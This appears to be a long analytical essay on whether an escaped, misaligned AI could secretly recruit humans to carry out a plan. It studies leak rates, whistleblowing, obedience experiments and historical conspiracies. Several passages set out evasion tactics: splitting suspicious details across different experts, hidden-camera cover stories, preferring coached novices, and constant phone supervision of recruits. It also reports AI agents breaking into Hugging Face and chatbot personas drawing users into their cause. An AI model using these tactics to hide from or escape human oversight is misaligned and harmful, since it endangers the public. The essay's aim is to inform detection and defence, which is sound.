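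Krook assesses the liability of the user, the AI, the developer and the hired worker in five scenarios, including one with an anonymous user and one with a team of AI agents that give one another orders. Of the 20 combinations, he finds clear liability in only one, where a user sets out to commit a crime. This count slightly overstates the gap in liability, because five of the 20 concern the AI itself, which nobody can prosecute under current law. But the gap is real for a misaligned AI that has escaped its developers, because there might be no user and the worker could be the only person the police can find.

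English courts require someone who assists a crime to know its essential facts. A person who rents a van for a client who turns out to be a bank robber isn't liable if they had no idea, but may be if they strongly suspected a robbery and took care not to ask, because courts can treat wilful ignorance as knowledge. A mistake about the law is a much weaker defence than a mistake about the facts. A worker who knows exactly what the pyramid scheme does generally can't escape liability by saying they thought such schemes were legal.

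So the law gives recruits a reason to stop once they understand, but little reason to investigate before that. Krook would change this by making users and workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so prosecutors would not have to prove a guilty mind. He also expects courts to develop a duty of reasonable care when dealing with AI agents. Such rules would make people ask more questions, and an AI would have to put more effort into its cover stories. But most of the burden would fall on people who take $25 jobs and have the least chance of finding out who is behind the work. Someone who had already helped unknowingly might then be afraid to come forward.

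### How much an expert could build without guessing

Even without a change in the law, some workers would ask questions because their job requires it. Others can work from a written specification without knowing the purpose, and the client can judge the result against it. For example, a machinist can cut a part from a drawing and check every dimension without knowing what the part is for, and a programmer can write a module that converts one kind of file into another.

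Design is different because the designer has to trade off things the client wants, such as range and weight. An engineer building a trebuchet could have a carpenter shape the beam without explaining why. But the engineer himself had to know how heavy the stone was and how far it had to fly, which was enough to guess that the target was a wall.

A recruiter may also have to tell recruits what they are handling so that they can anticipate accidents. Feynman visited Oak Ridge because staff there were handling uranium solutions without understanding that too much in one place could start a nuclear chain reaction. The army had wanted to tell them as little as possible, but Los Alamos insisted that the plant's engineers learn the physics. Once they had, the engineers redesigned parts of the plant.

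At Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, thousands of people could work in ignorance because a smaller number of scientists and officers knew the whole plan, divided up the work, wrote the instructions and fitted the results together. A human conspiracy has to recruit and trust such planners, but an AI could do their job itself if it is as good at design as its performance in other technical fields suggests. It would then need outsiders mostly for tasks it could specify in full, which people can do without knowing the purpose. This is probably the defenders' best reply to the claim that skilled recruits would work out what was going on.

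The reply has limits, because plans go wrong when people work with real materials, and the person on the spot has to decide what to do. If a pump fails, a technician who doesn't know what it was cooling can't tell whether to shut everything down or wait until morning. The AI can answer by phone, but each answer reveals a little more. A recruiter that gives each worker only a fragment also has to move parts between sites and find the errors that appear when the parts are put together, and no worker will warn it that two fragments don't fit.

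How soon an expert would guess that a job serves a dangerous plan depends largely on how many odd details they see. Suppose that one in 10,000 contracts of a certain kind serves such a plan, and that each odd detail is ten times as common in those contracts as in innocent ones. An expert who notices one odd detail should put the odds of a dangerous plan at about 1 to 1,000, and would probably finish the job. An expert who notices four should think a dangerous plan about as likely as not. If the AI gave the four details to four different experts, none of them would put the odds above about 1 to 1,000.

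The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the details are independent, but a good cover story can explain several of them at once. Secrecy, cash payment and a stranger's startled face all make sense if the job is a hidden-camera prank. A bad cover story can raise suspicion instead, since a specialist may know that no real company in the business would need such pure material or so much of it. Beginners would miss this, which gives an AI another reason to prefer coached novices to experts.

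Experts can also infer secret work from what is missing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and that the leading researchers had gone quiet. He concluded that the researchers were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. An outsider might similarly notice if a misaligned AI bought up a scarce component or hired most of the people in a small specialty.

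But Flyorov was looking for a bomb, because physicists had been discussing the possibility for years. An engineer with doubts about a client in 2026 would more likely suspect tax evasion, drug money or a foreign government avoiding sanctions than a misaligned AI. Any of these suspicions might lead them to refuse the work. If they reported the client, though, they would probably report the wrong crime, and investigators would start by looking for a human suspect.

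## What do specialists do once they understand the stakes?

Critics of the comparison expect that most recruits who learn they are working for a misaligned AI will refuse, report it or change sides. But many specialists have understood that their work would do great harm, and a fair amount is known about what they did next.

### Captive specialists who resisted

No chronicle seems to name a siege engineer who deserted the Mongols or sabotaged a machine he built for them. This is only weak evidence that nobody did. Court historians had no reason to celebrate a deserter, and a man who got away would have taken care not to be found. Sabotage is even harder to detect. A catapult beam could have split because of a saw cut, green timber or bad luck, and the commander might not have known which. Mongol rulers expected some people to run. According to World History Encyclopedia, an ordinary soldier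 who deserted faced death, though the same rule may not have applied to craftsmen.

Other people who served the Mongols did turn against them when they saw a way out. Li Tan, a Chinese commander, had governed part of Shandong for the Mongols for about three decades when he rebelled in 1262 and declared for the Song. Kublai had held Li Tan's son hostage at court, but the son escaped before the revolt. The Song sent too little help, and Kublai's army trapped Li Tan in Jinan and killed him within months. The same year, Hülegü went to war with his cousin Berke, and some of Berke's horsemen who were serving in Hülegü's army fled to Egypt, where the Mamluk sultan gave them posts.

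Many people went over to the Mongols too. In 1211 the Jin commander sent an officer to the Mongols with a message, and the officer defected and told them where the Jin army was waiting. Lü Wenhuan defended Xiangyang for five years. After surrendering it, he entered Kublai's service and helped persuade other Song commanders to give up.

Italian writers left better records of individual engineers. In *Western Warfare in the Age of the Crusades*, John France describes how the emperor Frederick II besieged Brescia in 1238 with the help of an engineer named Calamandrinus. The defenders captured him in a raid and persuaded him to work for the city. France adds that Frederick had kept him in shackles, which may have made him easier to persuade. Some decades earlier, Marchesius of Crema had left his own side for the emperor Frederick Barbarossa, who rewarded him richly. Both men knew what they were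 building and for whom. Neither seems to have given up siege work on principle, and each went on doing it for a different employer.

The clearest evidence of sabotage comes from the Second World War. From late 1943 the SS sent concentration camp prisoners to build V-2 rockets in tunnels near Nordhausen in central Germany. About 60,000 people passed through the camp, Mittelbau-Dora, and its satellites, and around 20,000 of them died. Prisoners did much of the skilled assembly. Survivors described leaving screws loose, making bad welds and urinating on the wiring. The SS hanged around 200 prisoners it accused of sabotage, some of them from a crane in the tunnels while other prisoners had to watch.

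Some of the prisoners accused of sabotage had probably done nothing, and the V-2 was a hurried design that often failed for other reasons, so nobody knows how many rockets the prisoners spoiled. The factory still produced several thousand. Brave prisoners lowered the quality of the work but didn't stop it, even though nearly all the prisoners hated the people they worked for.

At Sachsenhausen, a camp north of Berlin, the SS made about 140 Jewish prisoners forge British banknotes, and in 1944 it told them to forge dollars as well. The prisoners believed that the SS would kill them once it no longer needed them, which gave them a reason to stall that an informed recruit would recognise. According to the survivor Adolf Burger, a Dutch printer named Abraham Jacobson spoiled the dollar plates for months by tampering with the gelatine. When the SS threatened to shoot the prisoners, they produced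 good notes within weeks, but too late to be of use.

This is the commitment problem from the recruit's side, and Jacobson responded to it by working slowly. A person who had guessed an AI's plan but was afraid to report it could do the same. An expert could do this more easily than a coached novice, because the AI that explained each step to the novice would know how long it should take.

### Experts who knew what they were making

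Unlike the prisoners at Nordhausen, who worked under guard, the scientists who designed the atomic bomb could resign, but all except one stayed.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos in early 1944 with the British team. He wanted the Allies to have a bomb in case Hitler got one. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he wrote forty years later, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany. He stayed for another nine months, then asked to leave when it became clear late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project.

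The security service then accused Rotblat, in a thick file, of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the agents had invented conversations, and the intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless. But he forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

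Holdren's obituary, *Retrospective*, calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. A few others had refused to join. Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain nuclear fission, turned down an invitation, saying she would have nothing to do with a bomb. Refusing is probably easier before you have colleagues, a house on the site and a half-finished problem.

Rotblat asked his colleagues why they stayed. The most common answer was scientific curiosity. They wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and would wait until after the test to argue about how to use the bomb. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He wrote that these groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide what happened to their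 work.

The Soviet germ-weapons programme produced a similar result on a larger scale. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and soon afterwards greatly expanded its secret programme. Biopreparat, the programme's nominally civilian organisation, employed an estimated 30,000 people, and the whole programme an estimated 60,000. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to Paris in October 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, resigned in 1992 and left for the United States that year. A few other scientists talked after the Soviet Union collapsed, but nobody of comparable rank had done so in the fifteen years before Pasechnik defected.

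The figure of two defectors among tens of thousands exaggerates how obedient the specialists were. Junior staff were often told only a cover story about vaccines, and few of those who knew the truth were allowed to travel. Someone who quietly moved to a hospital job would not appear in any history. Pasechnik defected while he was in Paris, out of the state's reach, which fits the pattern Kalyvas describes in civil wars.

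The critics also make a good point about both cases, that these people thought they were defending their own country. Rotblat's colleagues were at war with Japan, and many of them had fled from the Nazis. Alibek wrote that he had believed the United States was hiding its own germ-weapons programme. He visited American sites in December 1991, expecting to find it, but saw only abandoned buildings and ordinary laboratories. He resigned soon afterwards. Both Rotblat and Alibek left when they stopped believing that an enemy was building the same weapon. A recruit who knew that a client was a misaligned AI whose plans threatened everyone would not have held such a belief in the first place.

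The bomb scientists considered whether their work might kill their own families and concluded that it would not. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but Hans Bethe's calculations soon persuaded the group that it could not. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, told her that they would have given up the bomb if the odds of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe disputed that anyone had ever worked with such a number. Nobody had to act on it, so it is evidence only of what Compton thought he would have done.

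Some AI researchers now put the danger of their own field far higher and keep working in it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned with a public warning that both companies were gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, wrote that he personally thinks there is a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are.

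They had reasons for staying that an informed recruit would not have. Hubinger and Marks work on making AI safe, so their leaving might increase the risk. They were also describing a general danger, not a plan they knew a particular AI was carrying out. And they were speaking openly. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI. So worried insiders have usually stayed and spoken out, which a secretive recruiter could not tolerate for long.

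However, recruits could adopt one of the arguments for staying. Marks wrote that companies keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors. Someone hired by an AI could similarly reason that if they refuse, it will find another contractor. That is often true, which is why reporting can do much more good than refusing. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of success. If one worker refuses and the AI replaces them within a week, the chance might fall to 9.9%. If the worker reports it and the investigation halves the chance, it falls to 5%. With these invented numbers, reporting does fifty times as much good as refusing. Being replaceable is therefore a poor excuse for silence, but workers who feel replaceable do not always consider what reporting could achieve.

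### What people do and what they expect to do

Psychologists have found that decent people refuse harmful requests less often than we expect. *On the dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017) builds on an experiment that the two published with Paul van Lange in 2012. An experimenter at a Dutch university told students about a risky study of sensory deprivation, in which people are cut off from sight and sound. He asked each student to write an enthusiastic message to recruit others, and made it plain that he meant to hide the dangers. The student could report him to the university's ethics committee using forms in the room.

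Of the 149 students, 77% wrote the message, 14% refused and 9% reported the experimenter. The researchers described the same situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do. Only 4% thought they would obey, and nearly two thirds thought they would report it. Personality tests did not distinguish those who obeyed from those who did not.

The later experiment, with 600 students in Palermo, tested what makes refusal more likely by changing one circumstance at a time. This time the experimenter said that earlier volunteers had suffered anxiety and hallucinations after 24 hours, that he had not let some of them stop, and that his career mattered more to him than anyone's safety. He had no power over the students and had already paid them.

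| Situation | Share who refused |
|---|---|
| Alone with the experimenter | 21% |
| Told that earlier students had refused | 26% |
| After turning down another improper request | 42% |
| Also asked to attend a series of long meetings | 59% |
| Beside two people who openly refused | 76% |
| Only imagining the situation | 86% |

People hired one at a time by an AI, through a screen, would never sit beside a colleague who stood up and gave the money back. In Palermo, hearing that someone else had refused made little difference, perhaps because the student didn't have to face that person while obeying. Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos knew even less, because he could not tell them why he had left.

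But the effect of the meetings supports the critics. The prospect of a few tedious afternoons nearly tripled the share of students who refused to deceive others about a dangerous study. If a minor inconvenience makes so many more people refuse, a request that would lead to their own deaths should meet far more resistance. The students could also tell themselves that a university would never let anything terrible happen. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo add that some may have obeyed because they saw it as a favour to a likeable man, and that asking "What would you do?" suggests something is wrong.

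It also seems to matter whether the victim is present. In *Defying unjust authority*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010) told people to make increasingly hostile comments to someone who was failing a test, and only 30% followed the orders to the end. An AI's recruit, like the students who wrote to readers they would never meet, would usually be far from anyone the plan might hurt.

### When the request comes from a machine

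A professor at his own university has an authority that a chatbot may lack. In experiments with about 1,700 people, published in 2023, Lukas Lanz and colleagues found that participants were less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. Participants seem to have thought the AI had less of a mind, and so less right to be obeyed. This would help the critics' case, but only where the recruit knows that the client is an AI.

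Participants in other experiments showed no such resistance. Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues (2023) repeated a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which a scientist orders a volunteer to give electric shocks to a stranger. A humanoid robot played the scientist for half of the forty or so participants. About 90% obeyed to the end, whether the robot or a person gave the orders. The participants may have trusted the institute that put the robot there, as Luna's employees trusted Andon Labs.

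Advice can persuade people to do wrong when orders might not. Margarita Leib and colleagues (2024) had people roll a die in private and report the result for money, so they could lie without being caught. Those who first read advice to be dishonest cheated more, by about the same amount whether a person or an AI had written it. Telling them that an AI had written the advice made no difference. Advice to be honest had no clear effect. Someone who is already tempted may only want a reason, and an AI can keep supplying reasons.

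In 2025 Nils Köbis and colleagues published a larger set of experiments in *Nature*, mostly about people who delegate cheating to an AI. The researchers also had people, each alone at a computer, carry out a stranger's written instructions, much as an AI's recruits would. When the instructions were to cheat as much as possible, well under half of these people did so, while AI models usually complied.

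The stakes in these experiments were a few euros or a fictitious study. They are still the best evidence available, and they suggest that if an AI asks people to do something plainly wrong, between about a fifth and two thirds will refuse, depending on how it asks and what they would lose by refusing. Fewer would report the request. None of the experiments tested what people do when they believe that an AI is planning to take over, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve one that did.

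### People who might help willingly

Some people might help an AI because they love it or share its aims. The campaigns to save GPT-4o are an early sign of how strong such feelings can be. OpenAI released the model in 2024, and many users came to value its warm, often flattering manner. When the company replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It removed the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. OpenAI said only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, but thousands of people signed petitions to keep it, and some wrote that they were losing a partner or their closest friend.

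These people did nothing wrong. They asked a company to keep selling a product, and many just liked how it wrote. Grieving a lost companion is very different from helping it harm anyone. Still, they worked without pay to keep a model available, and the number of attached users is large. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

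A few people seem to have gone further at a model's suggestion. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez collected cases of users who, after long conversations with a chatbot, mostly GPT-4o, took up the cause of a persona the chatbot had adopted. They posted its manifestos about AI rights and shared prompts meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots. Lopez went looking for these cases, so they don't show how common the behaviour is. It is also unclear how much the model led and how much it played along. But the users knew they were working for an AI, and they did it without pay.

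Another possible motive is sharing the AI's aims. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has argued publicly since 2023 that AIs will succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this rather than resist it. He means a peaceful handover, and someone can hold this view and still be appalled by murder. The public is much less keen. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proved safe, or should never be developed, and 5% favoured fast development with little regulation.

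The share of people who would welcome humanity's replacement is presumably below 5%, since someone can want AI companies left alone without wanting that. Polls can't measure a group that small. In 2013 an American pollster found that 4% of voters believed shape-shifting reptiles controlled the world, and many of them were surely joking or answering at random. If the true figure were one adult in 10,000, the United States would still have more than 25,000 such people. Hardly any of them would run a power station or a chip factory, and even fewer would act on their opinion.

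The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo shows that trained people will occasionally go through with an attack. Its chemists and doctors, some from leading universities, made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people in their own society. They had lived for years in a closed community around a leader they could see, who told them believers would be saved. An AI might build such a following through a screen, but that would take time, and families and neighbours would notice, as they did with Aum.

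### The price of speaking up

An informed recruit who wants to report may still weigh the personal consequences. Many whistleblowers lose their jobs or resign under pressure, and some suffer years of harassment. Loyalty holds others back. Psychologists have found that people who care more about fairness than about loyalty are more willing to report wrongdoing. An AI's recruit would have no team to betray, so loyalty would hold them back less than it does most employees, unless they had become attached to the AI itself.

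Employees of AI companies are the most likely to see early signs of a misaligned system, and they have complained for years that speaking out is risky. *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* (South China Morning Post, 2024) reports that current and former staff wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns outside their companies. They asked for protection from retaliation.

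Since January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has forbidden the developers of the most advanced AI models to punish certain employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident, and the law expressly includes a model that evades its developer's control. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports inside the company and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

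The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an accountant who noticed a strange payment would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It also covers only reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act. An employee who went to a journalist or an outside research group might not be protected.

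A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 was partly about this kind of outside contact. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who then published a letter they had sent to its safety oversight groups. They wrote that they feared the way OpenAI had handled their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate a break-in by its own AI agents at the AI company Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. The letter said Balesni, who worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni thought OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety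 ahead of its short-term interests.

OpenAI denied this. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI also said that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It gave no details of what the three had shared, so outsiders can't tell which account is right or whether SB 53 would have protected the researchers. A company does need to keep some secrets, including ones that would help people misuse its models. But other employees had only the same few facts to go on, and a cautious one might have decided to say less to outsiders.

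Coxon's experience was happier, at least in public. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Within a month he was due to testify before the New York City Council. *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the council's speaker had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward. But Coxon had resigned before he spoke, so his employer could not fire him. He also did not need to reveal a secret document, because he was warning about a race that anyone could read about.

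These protections matter most if a misaligned AI stays inside the company that built it and waits, because the people who might catch it are then the safety staff SB 53 covers. The protections would do little for a contractor whom an escaped AI had hired through a sham company. That contractor has no employer to sue and may already have broken the law. They would need a prosecutor's promise of leniency and some reason to think the police would believe them.

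## How many recruits can keep a secret, and does one report suffice?

An engineer who deserted the Mongol camp at Xiangyang could have described the new trebuchet to the garrison. Such news sometimes matters a great deal in open war, as when a Jin officer defected in 1211 and gave away the position of a whole army. But the people of Xiangyang already knew who was attacking them and why, and Kublai could have continued the siege with his other crews.

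A misaligned AI that people could still switch off would depend on nobody looking for it. If one of its, say, 50 recruits went to the police, it could lose far more than a fiftieth of its workforce. Investigators might trace its payments, find the servers it rented and warn the other 49. They might also ask the recruit to go back to work and report what the AI asked for next.

One report wouldn't always do so much damage. The recruit may know only an email address, which the AI can abandon. The AI may have copies of itself in a country that ignores foreign police. If it is still inside the company that built it, the managers, like the committee in *AI 2027*, may find it too useful to switch off on one person's word. And once an AI has an army or a government to protect it, secrecy matters much less to it. Agent-4, for example, wrote to dozens of governments under its own name.

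A report would therefore hurt an AI most at the start, when it can't defend itself and needs people most. This timing supports the critics' argument.

### A formula for leaks

People often say that a big secret can't last because somebody would talk. The physicist David Robert Grimes, in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), tried to put numbers on this. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing, for example, would have needed too many accomplices to stay secret. His formula is

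L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here L is the chance that the secret has come out after t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is each person's chance of giving it away in a given year, on purpose or by accident. exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. The formula leaves out discovery by outsiders, such as a bank that notices a strange payment.

Each person keeps quiet for a year with probability 1 − p, and all N do with probability (1 − p)^N. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one leak in a year. Grimes treats this as a steady yearly rate, and the exponential in the formula converts it into the chance of at least one leak over t years.

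Suppose an AI has 50 informed recruits for two years, and each has a 1% chance of revealing the secret in any year. The chance that all 50 keep quiet for a year is 0.99^50, or about 0.605. Treating the remaining 0.395 as the yearly rate of exposure, the chance of exposure within two years is 1 − exp(−2 × 0.395), or about 55%.

A simpler calculation gives a higher answer. Fifty people over two years have 100 separate chances to talk, and 1 − 0.99^100 is about 63%. The answers differ because Grimes uses the chance of at least one leak in a year as if it were the average number of leaks. That chance cannot exceed 1, so by his formula even a million people who were each very likely to talk would have a 37% chance of keeping a secret for a year. This is also why the largest conspiracies in his results all take a little over three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure, however many people they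 involve. When leaks are rare, the two methods agree closely.

The paper also contained a mistake, which readers found within days. Grimes had applied the formula to groups that shrink as their members die, and his graphs showed the chance of exposure rising and then falling. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, compared this to dead patients springing back to life. A secret that has come out can't become a secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adds up the changing rate over time instead of using only its final value:

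L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ (1 − (1 − p)^N(s)) ds)

N(s) is the number of people who know the secret at time s. When that number is constant, the corrected formula reduces to the original, so the main results did not change. An AI's circle of recruits would probably grow, though. If 25 people knew the plan in the first year and 50 in the second, the corrected formula gives about a 46% chance of exposure. Dismissing recruits wouldn't lower N(s), because they would still know the secret.

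### Nobody has measured the leak rate

The 1% in that example is invented. Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed PRISM, a mass surveillance programme run by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Peter Buxtun, a public health employee, exposed the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI.

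Grimes assumed that by the time each secret came out, its chance of exposure had reached at least one half. Turning his formula round then gives a minimum for p:

p > 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N)

For PRISM, Grimes assumed that the NSA's whole staff of 30,000 kept the secret for six years, which gives about a 4 in a million chance of a leak per person per year. Tuskegee gives nearly the same figure. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gives 245 in a million, about 60 times as high. Grimes used the lowest figure to give conspirators every advantage.

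The table applies his original formula to 50 people over two years.

| Basis for p | p per person per year | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, if all 30,000 staff knew | 0.00000409 | 0.04% |
| FBI forensics, if all 500 staff knew | 0.000245 | 2.4% |
| PRISM, if only 300 people knew | 0.000409 | 4% |
| Invented: one in a hundred | 0.01 | 55% |
| Invented: one in ten | 0.1 | 86% |

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen, in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), objects to nearly every step of the estimate. The sample contains only secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't. The size of an agency says little about how many of its staff know a particular secret. The Tuskegee doctors published their work in medical journals, so the study was not secret in the usual sense. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted only the 25 years after penicillin became the cure, although the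 researchers deceived their subjects for 40.

Leaving out secrets that lasted makes p too high, but counting every employee as an accomplice makes it too low. Grimes acknowledges both problems and thinks the second is larger. The dispute over Tuskegee matters less for the arithmetic, because using 40 years would lower that estimate only from 4.2 to 2.6 in a million. If 300 people knew about PRISM instead of 30,000, p would rise a hundredfold.

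The journal's handling editor, replying to the complaints on its website, said that three estimates were better than none. That's a fair defence for Grimes's own purpose, because a faked moon landing might have needed 411,000 accomplices by his count, and with that many people even the lowest estimate of p implies exposure within a few years. With 50 recruits, the result depends almost entirely on which p one picks.

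An informed recruit would probably be much worse at keeping secrets than the average NSA employee. The agency had vetted its staff, could have them prosecuted, and employed many people who believed in its work. Few people would believe in a plan that endangered their own children. In the Dutch experiment, where reporting was easy, 9% of the students reported. A devoted follower of an AI might be as discreet as any spy, but nobody has measured p for either kind of recruit.

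Grimes also worked out how many people can share a secret for five years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure. At his lowest p, the answer is about 2,500. If p were one in a hundred, the answer would be one.

In the model, people leak independently of one another. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) adds that the model is memoryless, meaning the chance of a leak next week doesn't depend on how long people have already kept quiet. But real recruits might all read the same alarming news story and react together. If the 50 always reacted alike, the chance of a leak over two years would be the same as for a single person, about 2%. Grimes expects that removing conspirators would spread panic among the others, so an AI that hurt one recruit to silence the rest might raise p.

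Only people who know about the deception count towards N. If three of the 50 know whom they serve, a p of one in a hundred gives about 6%, down from 55%. If none knows, the formula gives zero, which is a little too low because a driver might still mention odd deliveries to a friend in the police. But uninformed recruits have little to leak, and on sites like RentAHuman they may be unable to tell whether the client is a person.

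### Secrecy and control

Keeping recruits ignorant makes them harder to direct. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro, in *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (2008), found that covert groups have struggled with this since the 1880s. Leaders have to leave planning and fundraising to people who may have different goals or see less of the political situation. They can send more instructions and ask for more reports, but the police might intercept any message.

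Shapiro uses a small model to describe a leader's choice of whether to communicate with an operative. The leader knows the best target, θ, and the operative does not. Even with full information, the operative would prefer a different target, θ − d, where d measures how far apart their preferences are. Sending a message about θ gets the leader better obedience than leaving the operative to guess, but it also makes it more likely that the government will find them and the attack will fail. When d is large, the operative has reason to doubt the message, because the leader may be misrepresenting θ.

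In November 1986 the French police seized a large store of papers belonging to ETA, the armed Basque separatist group, at the Sokoa chair factory. The papers showed how ETA was organised, and Shapiro and Siegel (2012) report in *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* that the French and Spanish police used them to carry out a series of damaging raids. ETA kept written records even after the seizure. The next year, the police caught one of its top leaders carrying a chart of the group's structure.

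Shapiro and Siegel argue that covert groups have practical reasons to keep records. Because chance affects outcomes so much, a leader can't tell from one failed operation whether the operative was lazy or unlucky, and needs a track record to judge. A group with few possible recruits also can't dismiss everyone who disappoints it. And when leaders die or go to prison, their successors need something in writing. Of 90 memoirs by members of terrorist groups, 57 described serious problems of this kind between leaders and members, and 25 mentioned monitoring that made the group less secure. The second figure may be too low, because people who write memoirs tend to leave out routine paperwork such as expense claims.

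An AI could avoid some of these problems. It could talk to every recruit all day without getting tired, and watch through a phone camera to see whether a pump failed because of bad luck or bad work. It wouldn't need to keep paper records. Shapiro and Siegel's *Underfunding in Terrorist Organizations* describes middlemen who may skim off money and whom leaders can't watch closely for security reasons. Copies of the AI could do the middlemen's work instead, and if the police shut one down, another could take over with the same records.

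But constant supervision would leave its own traces. Each conversation passes through a recruit's phone and a network, and the AI has to run on somebody's computers. Encryption hides the words, but not that a phone is in touch with the same service for ten hours a day. It also can't stop a recruit from photographing the screen with a second phone. If one AI supervises everybody, its habits of phrasing or payment might help investigators connect recruits who have never met.

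Watching recruits doesn't make them obedient either. A recruit can leave the phone at home and walk to a police station. The AI might notice the silence and guess the reason, but it would still need a way to stop the recruit or limit the damage. A recruit with a difficult job also has to know something about its purpose, which is the same problem Shapiro's leader has with θ. An AI would probably get more control for the same risk than ETA's leaders did, but it would still face the same trade-off.

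ETA also survived the raids and did not dissolve until 2018. But everyone knew that ETA existed, so it only had to hide its members and plans. An AI at an early stage would have to hide that there was anything to look for.

### From a report to a response

Grimes assumes that any leak is enough to expose a secret. Hagen replies that in all three of Grimes's cases, earlier warnings had achieved very little. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, said in 2006 that the telephone company was helping the NSA collect huge amounts of data. The press reported it and Congress took an interest, but not much happened. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also spoke out before Snowden did, and Drake faced prosecution. Snowden succeeded where they hadn't because he brought documents.

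Buxtun tried repeatedly to draw attention to the Tuskegee study before he succeeded in 1972. A group of Black professionals, including Public Health Service employee Bill Jenkins, had sent an editorial about it to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, but nothing came of it. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI, and lost his job after he took the matter to the Department of Justice. Grimes's estimates of p therefore measure how often somebody leaks successfully, and people may have tried much more often.

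A recruit's report would have to reach someone able to act, convince them, and lead to action in time. Suppose the chances of these are 80%, 50% and 50%, so that one report in five succeeds. If each of 50 informed recruits has a 1% chance of reporting in a year, each has only a 0.2% chance of reporting successfully. Grimes's formula then gives a 17% chance of at least one successful report over two years, compared with 55% for a report of any kind. These figures are also invented, and they treat reports as independent, although a second recruit with the same story would make the first much easier to believe.

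The hardest part of reporting the AI might be convincing anybody. A recruit's main evidence would often be a set of chat messages, which anyone can fake, and the AI could supply forged messages that pointed to somebody else. Bank records and crates of equipment are better evidence. The authorities would also hear from people who were mistaken. Suppose they receive 1,000 reports of a plotting AI, of which one is true, and their first check passes 90% of true reports and 5% of false ones. They would then have to investigate about 50 false reports and probably the true one.

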